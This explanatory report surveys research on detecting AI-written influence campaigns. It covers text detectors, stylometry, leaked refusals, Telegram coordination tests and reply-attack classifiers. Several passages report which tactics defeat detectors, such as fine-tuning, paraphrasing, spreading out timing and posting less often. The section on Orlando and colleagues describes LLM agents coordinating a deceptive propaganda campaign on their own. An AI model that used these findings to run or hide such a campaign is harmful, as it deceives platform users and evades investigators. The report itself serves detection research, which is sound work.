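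Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, generated 505,159 English posts on 11 controversial topics and compared them with human tweets from before March 2022. Some of the generated posts came from standard models and others from models fine-tuned (trained further) on ordinary tweets to imitate their style. The table shows accuracy for GPT-4o, where guessing would score 50%.

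| Detector | Standard model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the same model's posts | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars, default settings | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

The classifier's scores are unrealistic for an investigation, because an operator would not give investigators a private model's output to train on. Classifiers trained only on posts from standard models scored between 50% and 56% on posts from fine-tuned models. Dawkins and colleagues used models from 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

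Paraphrasing can make text easier or harder to classify. When GPT-4o paraphrased human tweets, GPTZero's accuracy was 68.7% after one round and 77.5% after three. Paraphrasing can also make detectors flag human writing more often. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of unaltered human documents. After paraphrasing, Binoculars flagged 14% of those documents, one version of the statistical detector Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%, and a trained classifier flagged 7%. If software did the paraphrasing, these results are not simply mistakes, because a machine chose some of the words, even though a person supplied the ideas and wrote the original draft.

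Performance also differs by language. *MultiSocial* (Macko, Kopal and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 detectors on posts in 22 languages from five platforms. Detectors trained on the dataset had an AUC between 0.95 and 0.98, while the best of the others reached 0.76. One detector, Binoculars, had an AUC of 0.80 in English but 0.64 in Ukrainian.

Detection was not always easiest in English. LLM-Deviation, a statistical detector, had an AUC of 0.80 in English and 0.94 in Hungarian. Its AUC for all languages together was 0.75, lower than in almost every individual language, probably because a score that would be suspicious in one language is normal in another. If so, an analyst cannot safely use one threshold for all of them.

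This makes comparisons between countries or platforms hard to interpret. *Beyond speculation* (2025) ran detectors on multilingual collections of disinformation. In one collection, X had the lowest share of flagged posts of any platform. In another, the share was highest for French and English. People may use AI more in some places, or the detectors may work differently there.

### Why a positive result shows neither coordination nor deception

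Many genuine people write with AI. Dawkins and colleagues point out that it helps those who are not fluent in the language of a discussion. Suppose that 5% of a million genuine users post with AI assistance, and that an operation adds 500 AI-written personas. A perfect detector of AI text would flag 50,500 accounts, of which about 1% belong to the operation. Treating every flagged account as deceptive would wrongly accuse 50,000 genuine users.

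Real detectors also flag people who have not used AI, and Dawkins and colleagues warn that this may happen more often to some demographic groups than others. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measured how often it happens, using essays that university applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. The "AI" labels from GPTZero and Pangram, another commercial detector, had very low false-positive rates. But GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted lower confidence. Full essays also give a detector much more text than posts do.

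The rate was higher per applicant than per essay because each applicant had submitted several essays. The same would happen with social media accounts. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of posts and its errors are independent, an ordinary account with 100 posts has a 63% chance of at least one flag. An investigator should therefore look at the share of an account's posts that the detector flags.

A negative result does not clear an account either. Its operator may be using a fine-tuned model or paying people to write.

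### Writing style

Stylometry identifies authors by habits such as punctuation, sentence structure and the use of small words like "but" and "of". A style embedding does this with a neural network trained to place texts by the same author close together, even if they are about different subjects.

*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) compared the two kinds of embedding on Reddit comments altered in various ways to evade detection. The style-based detector had an average AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.73 for a meaning-based detector and 0.70 for Binoculars. The style-based and meaning-based detectors both had 100 examples of the original model's writing to compare against, so the examples cannot explain why style did better than meaning. Binoculars did not have these examples, and investigators may not have them either.

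A stronger rewriting method defeated all the detectors when they had only one text. Detection recovered as Rivera Soto and colleagues pooled more texts, which makes sense statistically. If machine-written posts scored on average 0.2 standard deviations higher than human ones, a detector with one post would have an AUC of 0.56, barely better than chance. Averaging 100 independent posts would widen the gap to 2 standard deviations and raise the AUC to 0.92. A persona that posts every day for months therefore gives investigators much more evidence than any single message.

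However, a shared style may identify the model rather than the operator. *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) describes stylistic regularities that models acquire in training and that may persist across different prompts. When one employee wrote the posts for several fake accounts, a common style was evidence of a common author. But ChatGPT is so widely used that two accounts that both sound like it may be run by unrelated people.

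A privately fine-tuned model might leave a more distinctive trace. Dawkins and colleagues trained a classifier on posts from one fine-tuned Llama model, and it recognised that model's posts with 86.4% accuracy. A classifier trained on posts from a closely related model reached 78.2%. Investigators who already have confirmed posts from an operation might be able to train a detector to find the rest, although these experiments did not involve a real operation.

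Style can also reveal a change within one account. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes StyloCPA, which looks for sudden shifts in the sentence structure or predictability of an account's posts. Such a shift may mean that someone has sold or automated the account, or that the owner has started using a writing assistant. A change of device at the same time would make a sale much more likely.

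### Refusals and leaked instructions

Accounts sometimes post text meant for their operators, such as a model's refusal to write something. The best-known early example is the fox8 botnet on Twitter. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) examines 1,205 of the botnet's "self-revealing" tweets, many of which contained phrases such as "as an AI language model". It attributes 81.3% of the 1,205 tweets to requests for harmful or negative content that broke OpenAI's rules, and 12.3% to tasks the model could not do, such as browsing Twitter. These percentages don't show what the botnet usually posted, because harmful requests are more likely to produce refusals.

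By 2024 some operators had moved to models that refuse fewer requests. Linvill and Warren inferred that the network in *Digital Yard Signs* began with an OpenAI model, because a reply in May named the company. In June the network switched to Dolphin, a model tuned to have fewer restrictions. Text that revealed the use of AI still leaked into posts after the switch. Some posts ended with notes about how the text complied with the user's request, and one note mentioned an instruction to take a right-wing perspective.

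Slips may have become rarer since then. Alethea reported at least one apparent error message from the PromptPasta network, which averaged 390 posts a day over 90 days, or about 35,000 in total. Macko and colleagues found failure phrases in about 1% of the generated texts in the *MultiSocial* dataset. At that rate, the PromptPasta network would have produced about 350. The comparison is rough because Alethea did not give a full count.

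Alethea reproduced the error message word for word with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reasonably called this suggestive but not conclusive. It also asked Gemini about the message, and the response was that it sounded like a Google model. This adds very little, because a chatbot's answer about where a text came from is not reliable evidence.

Slips can still help to confirm a suspicion. The researcher Elise Thomas told DW, in *AI-driven bot network trying to help Trump win US election* (2024), that she noticed accounts that seemed wrong, then searched their posts for "refusals and confessions". She had found at least several dozen accounts before publishing. Context matters, because a person may quote such a phrase as a joke and an openly labelled bot can produce one too. A leaked instruction is more informative than a refusal because it can show which side the operator told the model to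 take. AI companies can look for such instructions in their own records without waiting for an account to make a mistake.

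## Controlled tests against campaigns written by language models

Researchers rarely have a full list of the accounts in a real operation, so they usually cannot tell how many a detector missed. Some researchers therefore create the campaigns themselves.

### Where the labels come from

Without a controlled test, researchers usually take their labels from a platform's takedown list. When Smith and colleagues tested the Clemson method, they had to assume that Twitter had found every coordinated account on each topic, so correctly flagging one that Twitter had missed counted as an error. Suspensions are less reliable labels than takedown lists. *Identifying Coordinated Accounts on Social Media through Hidden Influence and Group Behaviours* (2020) rejects them because Twitter also suspends accounts for reasons unrelated to coordination, such as spam, and because some violators are still active.

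People cannot reliably label accounts either. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites a crowdsourcing test in which volunteers labelled social spambots with under 24% accuracy. Releasing AI-run accounts on a live platform would give perfect labels, but it would deceive real users.

In BotSim, an early controlled test, Qiao and colleagues collected a year of activity by 1,907 real users of six news forums on Reddit. They had GPT-4o-mini run 1,000 invented accounts that posted and commented in an offline copy of those forums. They then tested 11 existing bot detectors on the combined data. One detector that used only text reached 67.6% accuracy, barely better than the 66% or so it would have reached by calling every account human. The best detector, which also used connections between accounts, reached 89.9%.

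Qiao and colleagues conclude that detectors perform worse against bots driven by language models. Most of the 11 detectors scored lower on BotSim than on older datasets that people had labelled by hand, but eight had a higher F1 on BotSim than on TwiBot-22, a large Twitter dataset with less careful labels. The older data come from Twitter rather than Reddit, so the platform and the labelling changed along with the bots. BotSim also tests only whether a detector can recognise an account as a bot, so it provides little evidence about whether the detector could link the bots to each other.

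### Inserting campaigns into real Telegram data

In *TeleTwin*, Despoina Antonakaki and Sotiris Ioannidis tested coordination directly. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025. A channel is a one-way feed whose posts subscribers can read and other channels can forward. About a fifth of the messages concerned the conflicts in Gaza and Iran.

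The researchers then added campaign channels and used Qwen2.5-72B, a language model that anyone can download, to write their posts. Each channel imitated the voice of a real one and published ten cover posts a day about real headlines, plus either one or four posts a day pushing the campaign's message. The messages were all fictional, such as a claim that an invented relief group was diverting aid convoys, and the researchers published nothing on Telegram itself.

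The 20 campaign configurations differed in several ways:

- Wording: exact copies, paraphrases, a mixture of English and Russian, or a restatement in each channel's own voice.
- Timing: all posts within five minutes of each other, or over six hours.
- Size: 5, 10 or 20 channels.
- Links: a shared web address, or none.
- Period: a calm fortnight in July, or the fortnight in June that began with the Iran–Israel war.
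- Message: a claim with distinctive invented names, or a vague rumour.
- Volume: four campaign posts a day, or one.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis did not test every combination, but they generated each configuration three times and averaged the results.

Five detectors searched the data for pairs of channels that behaved alike. The first looked for identical text and the second for identical links, in both cases posted within an hour of each other. The third looked for channels that posted in the same two-minute intervals more often than expected from how active they were. The fourth and fifth compared posts up to six hours apart, the fourth by their words and two-word phrases and the fifth by their meaning, using multilingual embeddings.

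Counting matches was not enough, because large news channels cover the same events and so match each other often. Antonakaki and Ioannidis therefore adjusted for volume. The tie between channels i and j is

w = c ÷ √(nᵢnⱼ)

where c is the number of matching pairs of posts and nᵢ and nⱼ are the numbers of original posts on the two channels. If two news channels have 1,000 posts each and 30 matches, their tie is 0.03. Two small channels with 50 posts each and 15 matches have a tie of 0.30, ten times stronger with half as many matches. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties.

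### Results by detector

The table gives the AUC of each detector for some of the configurations. Except where noted in the first column, each campaign had ten channels, four campaign posts a day and no links, and ran in the calm period. The last column gives the meaning detector's precision among its k top-ranked channels, where k is the number of channels in the campaign.

| Campaign | Identical text | Same link | Synchrony | Similar wording | Similar meaning | Precision at the top |
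|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, with a link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, no link, five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| English and Russian over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
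| Own voice over six hours, wartime | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Vague paraphrases over six hours, one a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Vague, own voice over six hours, one a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

Each of the three simplest detectors looks for one habit and is useless when the channels don't show it. Identical-text matching detects copies perfectly, but its score falls to between 0.36 and 0.53 when each channel writes its own version. The synchrony detector's score falls from 0.95–0.97 to 0.42–0.54 when the channels spread their posts over six hours. Link matching is perfect when the channels share a link and no better than chance otherwise. Some scores are below 0.5, presumably because ordinary channels occasionally post the same agency headline and the campaign's channels do not.

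An operator can remove the wording signal with almost no loss, but dropping links can reduce visits to its websites, and spreading out posts can keep its topics from trending. Antonakaki and Ioannidis write that an operator can remove all three signals without losing anything, but the test could not measure these losses because its campaigns had no goal beyond posting.

The similar-wording detector catches paraphrased posts better than one might expect, probably because the invented names recur in every version. Its results for the own-voice campaigns may be slightly inflated, because in 3–6% of their posts the model failed to rewrite the message and the channel used the original text. The wording detector would catch these copies even if they were posted hours apart, while the identical-text detector would miss them because it has a one-hour window.

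Comparing meaning gave an AUC of 1.00 in all 18 configurations with four campaign posts a day, including those that mixed languages. At one post a day, the AUC was still 0.94 for paraphrases and 0.87 for own-voice posts, but the top of the ranking was nearly useless. On average, only one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the paraphrase campaign. For the own-voice campaign, about one in 30 did across all three versions. Both one-a-day campaigns also used vague messages, but vague messages at four a day were easy to find, so the lower volume must be the main reason these campaigns were harder to detect.

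### Why posting volume matters

A simplified calculation shows why the quiet campaigns disappear. It assumes that all versions of a campaign message match one another and that no other messages match.

- With four campaign posts a day, each channel publishes 14 posts. Two campaign channels have four matches a day, so their tie is 4 ÷ 14 = 0.29. Five such ties give a score of 1.43.
- With one a day, each channel publishes 11 posts. The tie is 1 ÷ 11 = 0.09, and the score is 0.45.

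Antonakaki and Ioannidis also measured the scores of 100 real channels in a week without a campaign. The median was 0.14, and a tenth of the channels scored above 0.44. A campaign channel scoring 1.43 would stand out. One scoring 0.45 would outrank about 90% of ordinary channels, which agrees well with the measured AUCs of 0.94 and 0.87. But a tenth of 195 channels is about 19, enough to fill the top ten places before the first campaign channel appears.

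The real detector misses some restatements and matches some cover posts, so the agreement is partly luck. Still, the calculation suggests that detection depends mainly on the campaign's share of each channel's output. The channels in the corpus averaged about 30 messages a day, so ten cover posts a day is rather few. Campaign channels that posted as often as the average would have been harder to find.

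The score adds up a channel's five strongest ties to other channels but does not measure whether those five are also tied to each other, as they would be in a campaign. A method that searches for whole groups might therefore do better, although news aggregators that copy the same agencies also form dense groups.

### Which ordinary channels the detectors flag

To compare errors, Antonakaki and Ioannidis set each detector's threshold so that it caught 80% of the campaign channels. The meaning detector then flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary channels when tested against campaigns with four posts a day, but 16.6% when tested against the quiet own-voice campaign. At the higher rate, it would wrongly flag about 32 of 195 ordinary channels while catching eight campaign channels.

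Error rates varied by type of channel. For that campaign, the meaning detector flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels, 29% of open-source intelligence aggregators and 27% of channels aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. In wartime, the wording detector flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels, 56% of the intelligence aggregators and 8% of Palestinian and Arab channels.

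Antonakaki and Ioannidis attribute this to channels that relay the same agencies or echo one another. The groups are small (62.5% of the Israeli channels is five out of eight), so the exact rates are unreliable. But Israeli channels went from the fewest false positives to the most when the detector and the period changed, so testing a detector for political bias once, in a quiet month, would not be enough.

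These error rates call for caution for two reasons. First, an investigator could not choose the same threshold, because finding the point that catches 80% of a campaign requires a list of its members. Second, nobody has established that the 195 real channels are independent. Antonakaki and Ioannidis cite research that describes Kremlin-related Telegram channels as a coordinated infrastructure, so some of the "false positives" may be channels that do coordinate, whether deceptively or not.

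### The same campaigns inside a simulation

Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram to study how channels would react to posts that never appeared on the real one. Qwen ran 100 of the simulated channels, each based on a real channel's posts from March to May. Another 20 channels, belonging to governments and state media, replayed their real messages. When a channel run by Qwen became active, the model read up to 12 recent messages and chose what to post or forward.

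The simulation followed events fairly well. Although the model received no information that a war had begun, the simulated daily number of posts about the conflicts correlated with the real number at 0.86, compared with 0.64 for the better of two simple statistical models. But the simulation understated the jump on the first day of the war, when such posts rose 2.2-fold in the simulation and 10.6-fold in reality.

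The simulation failed as a test bed for detectors. The meaning detector had found the paraphrase campaign perfectly in real data, but its AUC in the simulation was only 0.61 in one run and 0.58 in the other. The identical-text, link and synchrony detectors did no better than chance. In all six runs with a campaign, catching 80% of the campaign's channels meant also flagging 62 to 72 of the 120 ordinary channels.

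The main reason is that the simulated channels sounded alike, which would make any campaign hard to see among them. They used the same model to react to the same headlines, and their median score for similar meaning was 6.1, about 40 times the median of 0.14 for real channels.

A second change made detection harder. Campaign channels in the simulation posted as often as the channels they imitated, averaging 45.5 cover posts a day instead of ten. By the earlier calculation, four campaign posts out of 49.5 give a score of only 0.40, slightly below that of the quiet campaigns. So this campaign might have been hard to pick out of the real data too. Antonakaki and Ioannidis acknowledge that the two changes occurred together but did not test the busier channels against real ones.

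They also warn that real platforms could come to resemble the simulation as more people write with AI. Some shift in that direction seems plausible, but a close resemblance does not. Real users have their own opinions and use different models and prompts, whereas one model wrote for all 100 simulated channels.

The simulation showed ordinary channels restating a campaign's message, which the real data could not show. In some runs, each campaign channel had five ordinary channels among its readers. Those runs contained between 24 and 50 posts in which ordinary channels restated the message within a day, although they rarely or never forwarded the original. When ordinary channels could not see the campaign, none restated its message.

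Ordinary channels that adopted the message risked being falsely accused. In each of the two paraphrase runs, 15 ordinary channels adopted it and the meaning detector flagged 11 of them. It also flagged about half of the other 105, so adoption seems to have raised the risk but was far from the main cause of the errors. A test with a more realistic background, where the detector would flag few channels to begin with, would give better evidence of adoption's effect.

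The *TeleTwin* results come from public posts in English and Russian. The detectors had no data on devices, log-ins or registration dates, which a platform would have. A platform might also notice that the campaign channels had only two weeks of history, although real operations often use older accounts. One model wrote all the campaign text, and in the simulation a simple classifier could tell its posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96. A style detector might therefore have helped with the campaigns in real data, but the benchmark did not include one. In these respects the tests understate what a platform could do. On the other hand, a real operator might adapt to detection, and none of the test campaigns did.

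### Agents that coordinate without a script

The *TeleTwin* campaigns followed a schedule that researchers had written. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) left more decisions to the model. It simulated a network like X with 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were campaign agents instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 were ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

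Each run had 50 rounds, in which agents could post, comment, repost or follow. There were three conditions, with three runs of each:

- Shared goal: each campaign agent knew the aim but not who else was working towards it.
- Known teammates: each also had a list of the other nine.
- Collective decisions: every five rounds, the campaign agents reviewed their results and proposed tactics. A separate agent combined the proposals into a common plan.

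| Measure | Shared goal | Known teammates | Collective decisions | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of posts in meaning | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of reposted items | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of reposts that went to other campaign agents | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
| Share of possible ties among campaign agents that existed | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
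| Share of ties that went both ways | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.65 | – |

Orlando and colleagues emphasise that knowing who their teammates were led agents to coordinate almost as much as planning together did. It appears from the logs that this was partly because they imitated each other. Agents explained that they were reposting a message because teammates had already engaged with it, or repeating one that had done well. This would produce overlapping reposts and similar text.

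However, the agents that knew their teammates may not have coordinated entirely spontaneously. The paper's main text states that the agents received no explicit coordination guidelines, but an appendix describes the prompt for this condition as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". The shared-goal condition is therefore a better test of unscripted behaviour.

Although the campaign agents did not know who their teammates were, they directed 82% of their reposts to each other, compared with the 18% expected if they had chosen at random among the other 49 agents. They probably recognised each other from posts that used the secret hashtag or praised the candidate.

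So unscripted coordination left measurable traces, but Orlando and colleagues did not run a detector to see whether it would find the group. Their comparison may also make the campaign look more unusual than it would in practice, because the figures for ordinary agents appear to combine supporters and opponents of the candidate, who would write different things. A fairer comparison would be with genuine supporters, who might also use similar words and repost the same content. The researchers also did not instruct the agents to avoid detection.

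The differences between conditions are less certain than those between campaign and ordinary agents. Orlando and colleagues report highly significant increases in similarity, but their tests treat each pair of posts or agents as a separate observation. Pairs from the same run influence each other, and there were only three runs per condition. An increase in similarity from 0.89 to 0.90 would also make little difference to a detector.

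A group of ten is unusually easy to connect fully because it has only 90 possible directed ties, and about 80 existed when the agents knew their teammates. A network of several hundred personas would probably be much sparser. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026), a University of Southern California news article, reports that a later simulation with 500 agents gave consistent results, but includes no figures. In the same article, the researchers recommend that platforms look at whether accounts share the same content and quickly reinforce each other, rather than at individual posts. Their measurements are a reason to try this, although the false-positive rate is unknown.

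### Test designs that inflate scores

High scores can come from the way researchers assembled the data. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays and Schutzman (2023) examined datasets for Twitter bot detection, on which complex tools often seem almost perfect. Very simple decision rules using only a few features did nearly as well on most of them. Detectors trained on some datasets performed poorly on others. Hays and Schutzman conclude that the detectors had largely learned how each dataset was put together.

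Choosing ordinary accounts at random can easily cause this. Suppose all of an operation's accounts post about a disputed mine. If only 1% of random accounts mention the mine, a "detector" that searches for the word has an AUC of 0.995 against them, but only 0.5 against people who are already arguing about the mine. Researchers therefore try to match ordinary accounts by topic, but partial matching leaves some of the problem. Seckin and colleagues warn that their comparison accounts, although matched by hashtag, may also cover topics that the operation never touched, which a detector could use to tell the two groups apart.

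Another problem is that a detector can score much higher on accounts from the operation it learned from than on accounts from a different one. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, measured this difference on real Twitter operations, using ordinary accounts with similar topics and activity for comparison. Detectors that learned from one state's operations had a mean F1 between 0.84 and 0.92 on the same state's accounts, but between 0.52 and 0.55 on another state's, where guessing would give about 0.5.

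Ordinary users who are new to a classifier can also cause errors. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) found that performance fell when both the operation and the ordinary community were new, and false positives appeared to be a particular problem.

Mixing periods has a similar effect. If researchers split posts randomly between training and testing, a detector can learn a slogan from March and then be tested on posts from February. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026), a computer security paper, warns that such splits hide the changes a detector will face after deployment. It adds that choosing the detection threshold on the test data uses information that nobody would have in advance.

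Tian and Rizoiu's results suggest that detectors can perform much worse over time. One detector that judged accounts by their text had an F1 of 0.88 on the operations it was trained on and 0.66 on later operations by a state already represented in its training data. Their own detector scored 0.74 on operations from 2021 when its training data ran through 2020, but 0.55 when they left out the 2020 data.

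The detectors in *TeleTwin* did not learn from labelled campaigns, so they could not benefit from seeing the same operation twice. However, the test made detection easier by including ten campaign channels among 195 ordinary ones. That is almost 5% of the total, far more than an investigator should expect on a large platform.

Many tests use equal numbers of coordinated and ordinary accounts. In one test, Tian and Rizoiu's best detector caught 85% of the simulated operation accounts and wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary ones. At those rates, 89% of its flags would be correct if the two groups were the same size, but only 8% would be correct if one account in 100 were coordinated.

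## Accounts that hold conversations and change over time

The Telegram channels in *TeleTwin* published posts but never replied to anyone. On X or Reddit, a persona can post only in other people's threads, as the PromptPasta accounts did. Replies contain information that standalone posts lack, and an account that replies for months leaves a history that investigators can check for sudden changes or unnatural regularity.

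This evidence is relevant to whether software runs an account and to whether several accounts have the same operator. Either can be true without the other, since a hobbyist may run a single chatbot, and one operator may employ fifty people to write messages themselves under invented names.

### What a reply adds to the record

A reply shows which post it answers, who wrote that post and how long the account took to respond. The rest of the thread shows whether anybody answered and the account continued the exchange. None of this depends on wording, so investigators can compare two accounts that never write the same sentence.

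The simplest way to compare two accounts is to count the posts that both have replied to. Suppose each has replied to 40 of the 10,000 posts on a topic. If they chose posts at random, they would have 40 × 40 ÷ 10,000 = 0.16 in common on average, and the chance of three or more would be below 1 in 1,000. But a minister's announcement attracts far more replies than an unknown user's remark, so shared replies need the same correction for popularity as shared links.

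Investigators can also compare how long accounts take to reply. Someone who checks their phone between meetings may answer one post after two minutes and another after nine hours. If thirty accounts always answer after 5 to 15 minutes, software probably schedules their replies. This is better evidence of automation than of a common operator, because accounts run by unrelated customers of one automation service could show the same delays.

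Language models can now hold a conversation, so a long exchange is weak evidence that a person is writing. Looking at which accounts reply to each other may still help to find a coordinated group. If personas reply to each other to make a discussion look lively, many pairs of them will have exchanged replies in both directions, but groups of friends show the same pattern.

### Coordinated reply attacks

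In a coordinated reply attack, a group of accounts floods someone's posts with replies to harass or support the author, or to influence readers. In *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, Pote, Elmas and colleagues (2024) trained one classifier to recognise posts under attack and another to recognise the attacking accounts. Their data came from 43 archives of state-backed operations that Twitter released between 2018 and 2021.

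The archives contained 17.9 million replies to outsiders, from 44,425 accounts. Pote and colleagues treated five or more such replies to a tweet as the sign of an attack. Of the 15.3 million tweets that received at least one, only 96,041 met that threshold. The median attacked tweet received eight, though 54 tweets received more than 1,000. The median delay was three hours, so a detector that looked only for replies within minutes would have missed many of them.

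The targets were mostly influential, with a median of 22,540 followers. The Serbian operation had the most targets, 1,175, including 102 journalists and 99 state officials. Its replies supported President Aleksandar Vučić's side and derided opposition parties.

Both classifiers are random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They use eight properties of each reply:

- the likes, reposts and replies it received;
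- the mentions, hashtags and links it contained;
- its delay;
- its similarity in meaning to other replies to the same tweet, according to a multilingual embedding model.

Tweets have different numbers of replies, so the post classifier reduces each property to 12 summary statistics, such as the mean and quartiles. Adding the tweet's own counts of likes, reposts and replies gives 8 × 12 + 3 = 99 features. The account classifier summarises all the replies by one account using nine statistics per property, and adds four profile features, including the account's age, for a total of 76.

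| | Post classifier | Account classifier |
|---|---|---|
| What it tries to recognise | A tweet with at least five replies from an operation | An account that belongs to an operation |
| Test data | 3,866 attacked tweets, 3,866 others | 7,670 operation accounts, 7,670 others |
| Precision | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Recall | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.97 |

As in Tian and Rizoiu's test, the equal numbers make precision look better than it would be in practice. The post classifier's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 32% of the tweets that were not under attack. If one tweet in 100 were under attack, fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct.

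Pote and colleagues also tested the account classifier at the real proportions, with fewer than 1% of repliers belonging to an operation. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.96, but precision fell to 0.70 and recall to 0.72. That corresponds to roughly 5,500 correct flags and 2,400 wrong ones among 880,000 accounts, which is still impressive. However, all of these accounts had replied to tweets already known to be under attack. An investigator would have to find those tweets first, and the post classifier is much less accurate.

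The account classifier also works better on unfamiliar operations than the post classifier. Pote and colleagues trained each classifier on one group of operations and tested it on the others, which gave 30 combinations per classifier. On balanced data, flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.67. The account classifier beat that in 25 of the 30 combinations, and the post classifier in only three. Pote and colleagues conclude that the post classifier can generalise to some extent, but its scores suggest that it would need retraining, or at least a new threshold, for most new operations.

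The post classifier could also have learned from changes in the news or the audience over time. The comparison tweets came from the same authors as the attacked tweets, which controls for fame, but they were posted after the operation's last reply to each author.

Language models would affect the two classifiers differently. The account classifier relied most on similarity in meaning between replies to the same tweet. Paraphrasing would not remove that similarity, but giving each persona a different argument might. The post classifier relied most on the engagement replies received. Replies from the operations averaged 0.63 reposts, compared with 0.31 for ordinary replies. Better text does not remove this difference if an operator's accounts boost one another, as the Serbian accounts did. But Pote and colleagues could not tell how much of the engagement came from the operations themselves,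 and all their data predate ChatGPT.

A positive result from the account classifier means the account resembles known members of operations. It does not identify the operator, and if two operations attacked the same tweet, their accounts would get the same label. Activists also organise mass replies, so Pote and colleagues advise against labelling anyone without a thorough human check.

### Measuring how an account changes

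Operators sometimes change an account's purpose, for example by turning a neglected personal profile into a source of political links. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the amount of change in an account's behaviour can reveal automation or coordination. The method records only the type of each action and the type of content, not the content itself.

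It uses an existing notation called BLOC (Behavioral Languages for Online Characterization), which turns a timeline into a string of symbols. T is a post, r is a repost, p is a reply and a dot is a long pause. For example, a reply, a post and a repost with long pauses between them become p.T.r. A second string records whether each post contained text, links, hashtags, media or mentions.

The software cuts the strings into segments, for example at every pause longer than an hour or after every four actions. It then compares each segment with the previous one, or with everything before it. One measure of change is cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity). The table applies a simplified version to three invented accounts, with two segments of four actions each.

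| Account | First segment (posts, replies, reposts) | Second segment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 0.17 |
| Simple repost bot | 0, 0, 4 | 0, 0, 4 | 0 |
| Repurposed account | 3, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 3 | 0.90 |

Cosine distance ignores the order of actions. The alternative, compression distance, takes order into account. A program such as a zip compressor shortens repeated patterns, so if the second segment resembles the first, adding it makes the compressed file only slightly longer. With C for compressed length, the distance is

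(C(both segments together) − C(the shorter one)) ÷ C(the longer one)

where "shorter" and "longer" refer to the segments after compression. If two segments compress to 40 and 50 bytes separately and to 55 together, the distance is 15 ÷ 50 = 0.3. If they compress to 85 together, it is 0.9.

An account with many segments has many distances. The software counts how many fall into each of ten ranges, once for actions and once for content, which gives 20 numbers that describe the account. To classify it, the software finds up to ten labelled accounts with the most similar numbers and takes a vote among them.

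Human accounts usually changed a little, with most distances between 0.1 and 0.3. Bots changed either much less or much more, depending on the dataset. The method used only 20 features, none based on the meaning of the text, and had an F1 of 0.86 on 32,056 bots and 42,773 humans. Botometer-v4, an established bot detector that uses more than 1,000 features, had an F1 of 0.92.

Accounts in the same operation tended to change in similar ways, which is relevant to detecting coordination. The patterns differed between operations. Ariyarathne and colleagues compared their method with three older ones on 32 real operations and on the fox8 botnet, which used ChatGPT to write its posts.

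| Method | Mean F1, 32 operations | F1, fox8 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour change | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Synchronised activity | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| Shared reposts | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Shared hashtags | 0.56 | 0.34 |

Behaviour change scored highest of the four methods in 24 of the 32 operations. The older methods' scores varied more between operations. For example, shared reposts gave an F1 of 0.99 for one Ugandan operation and 0 for several Iranian and Chinese ones.

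The comparison is uneven, however. When the behaviour-change model classified an account, it had the correct labels of all the other accounts in the same operation. The older methods were designed to find groups without such labels. The result of 0.88 therefore shows how well an investigator who already knows most of an operation could recognise its remaining members. It is much weaker evidence of how well the model would find a new operation, since the patterns varied between operations. Ariyarathne and colleagues also used equal numbers of operation and control accounts, and reported the best result from several settings.

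The way the data were collected may also have helped the method. As in the timing tests, the operations' timelines were complete but the ordinary users' posts were only a partial sample, so the two are not directly comparable. Ariyarathne and colleagues limited the data to periods when the operations were active, but most control accounts still had sparse records. Gaps in those records could look like pauses, which matters because the best version of the method divides the strings at pauses.

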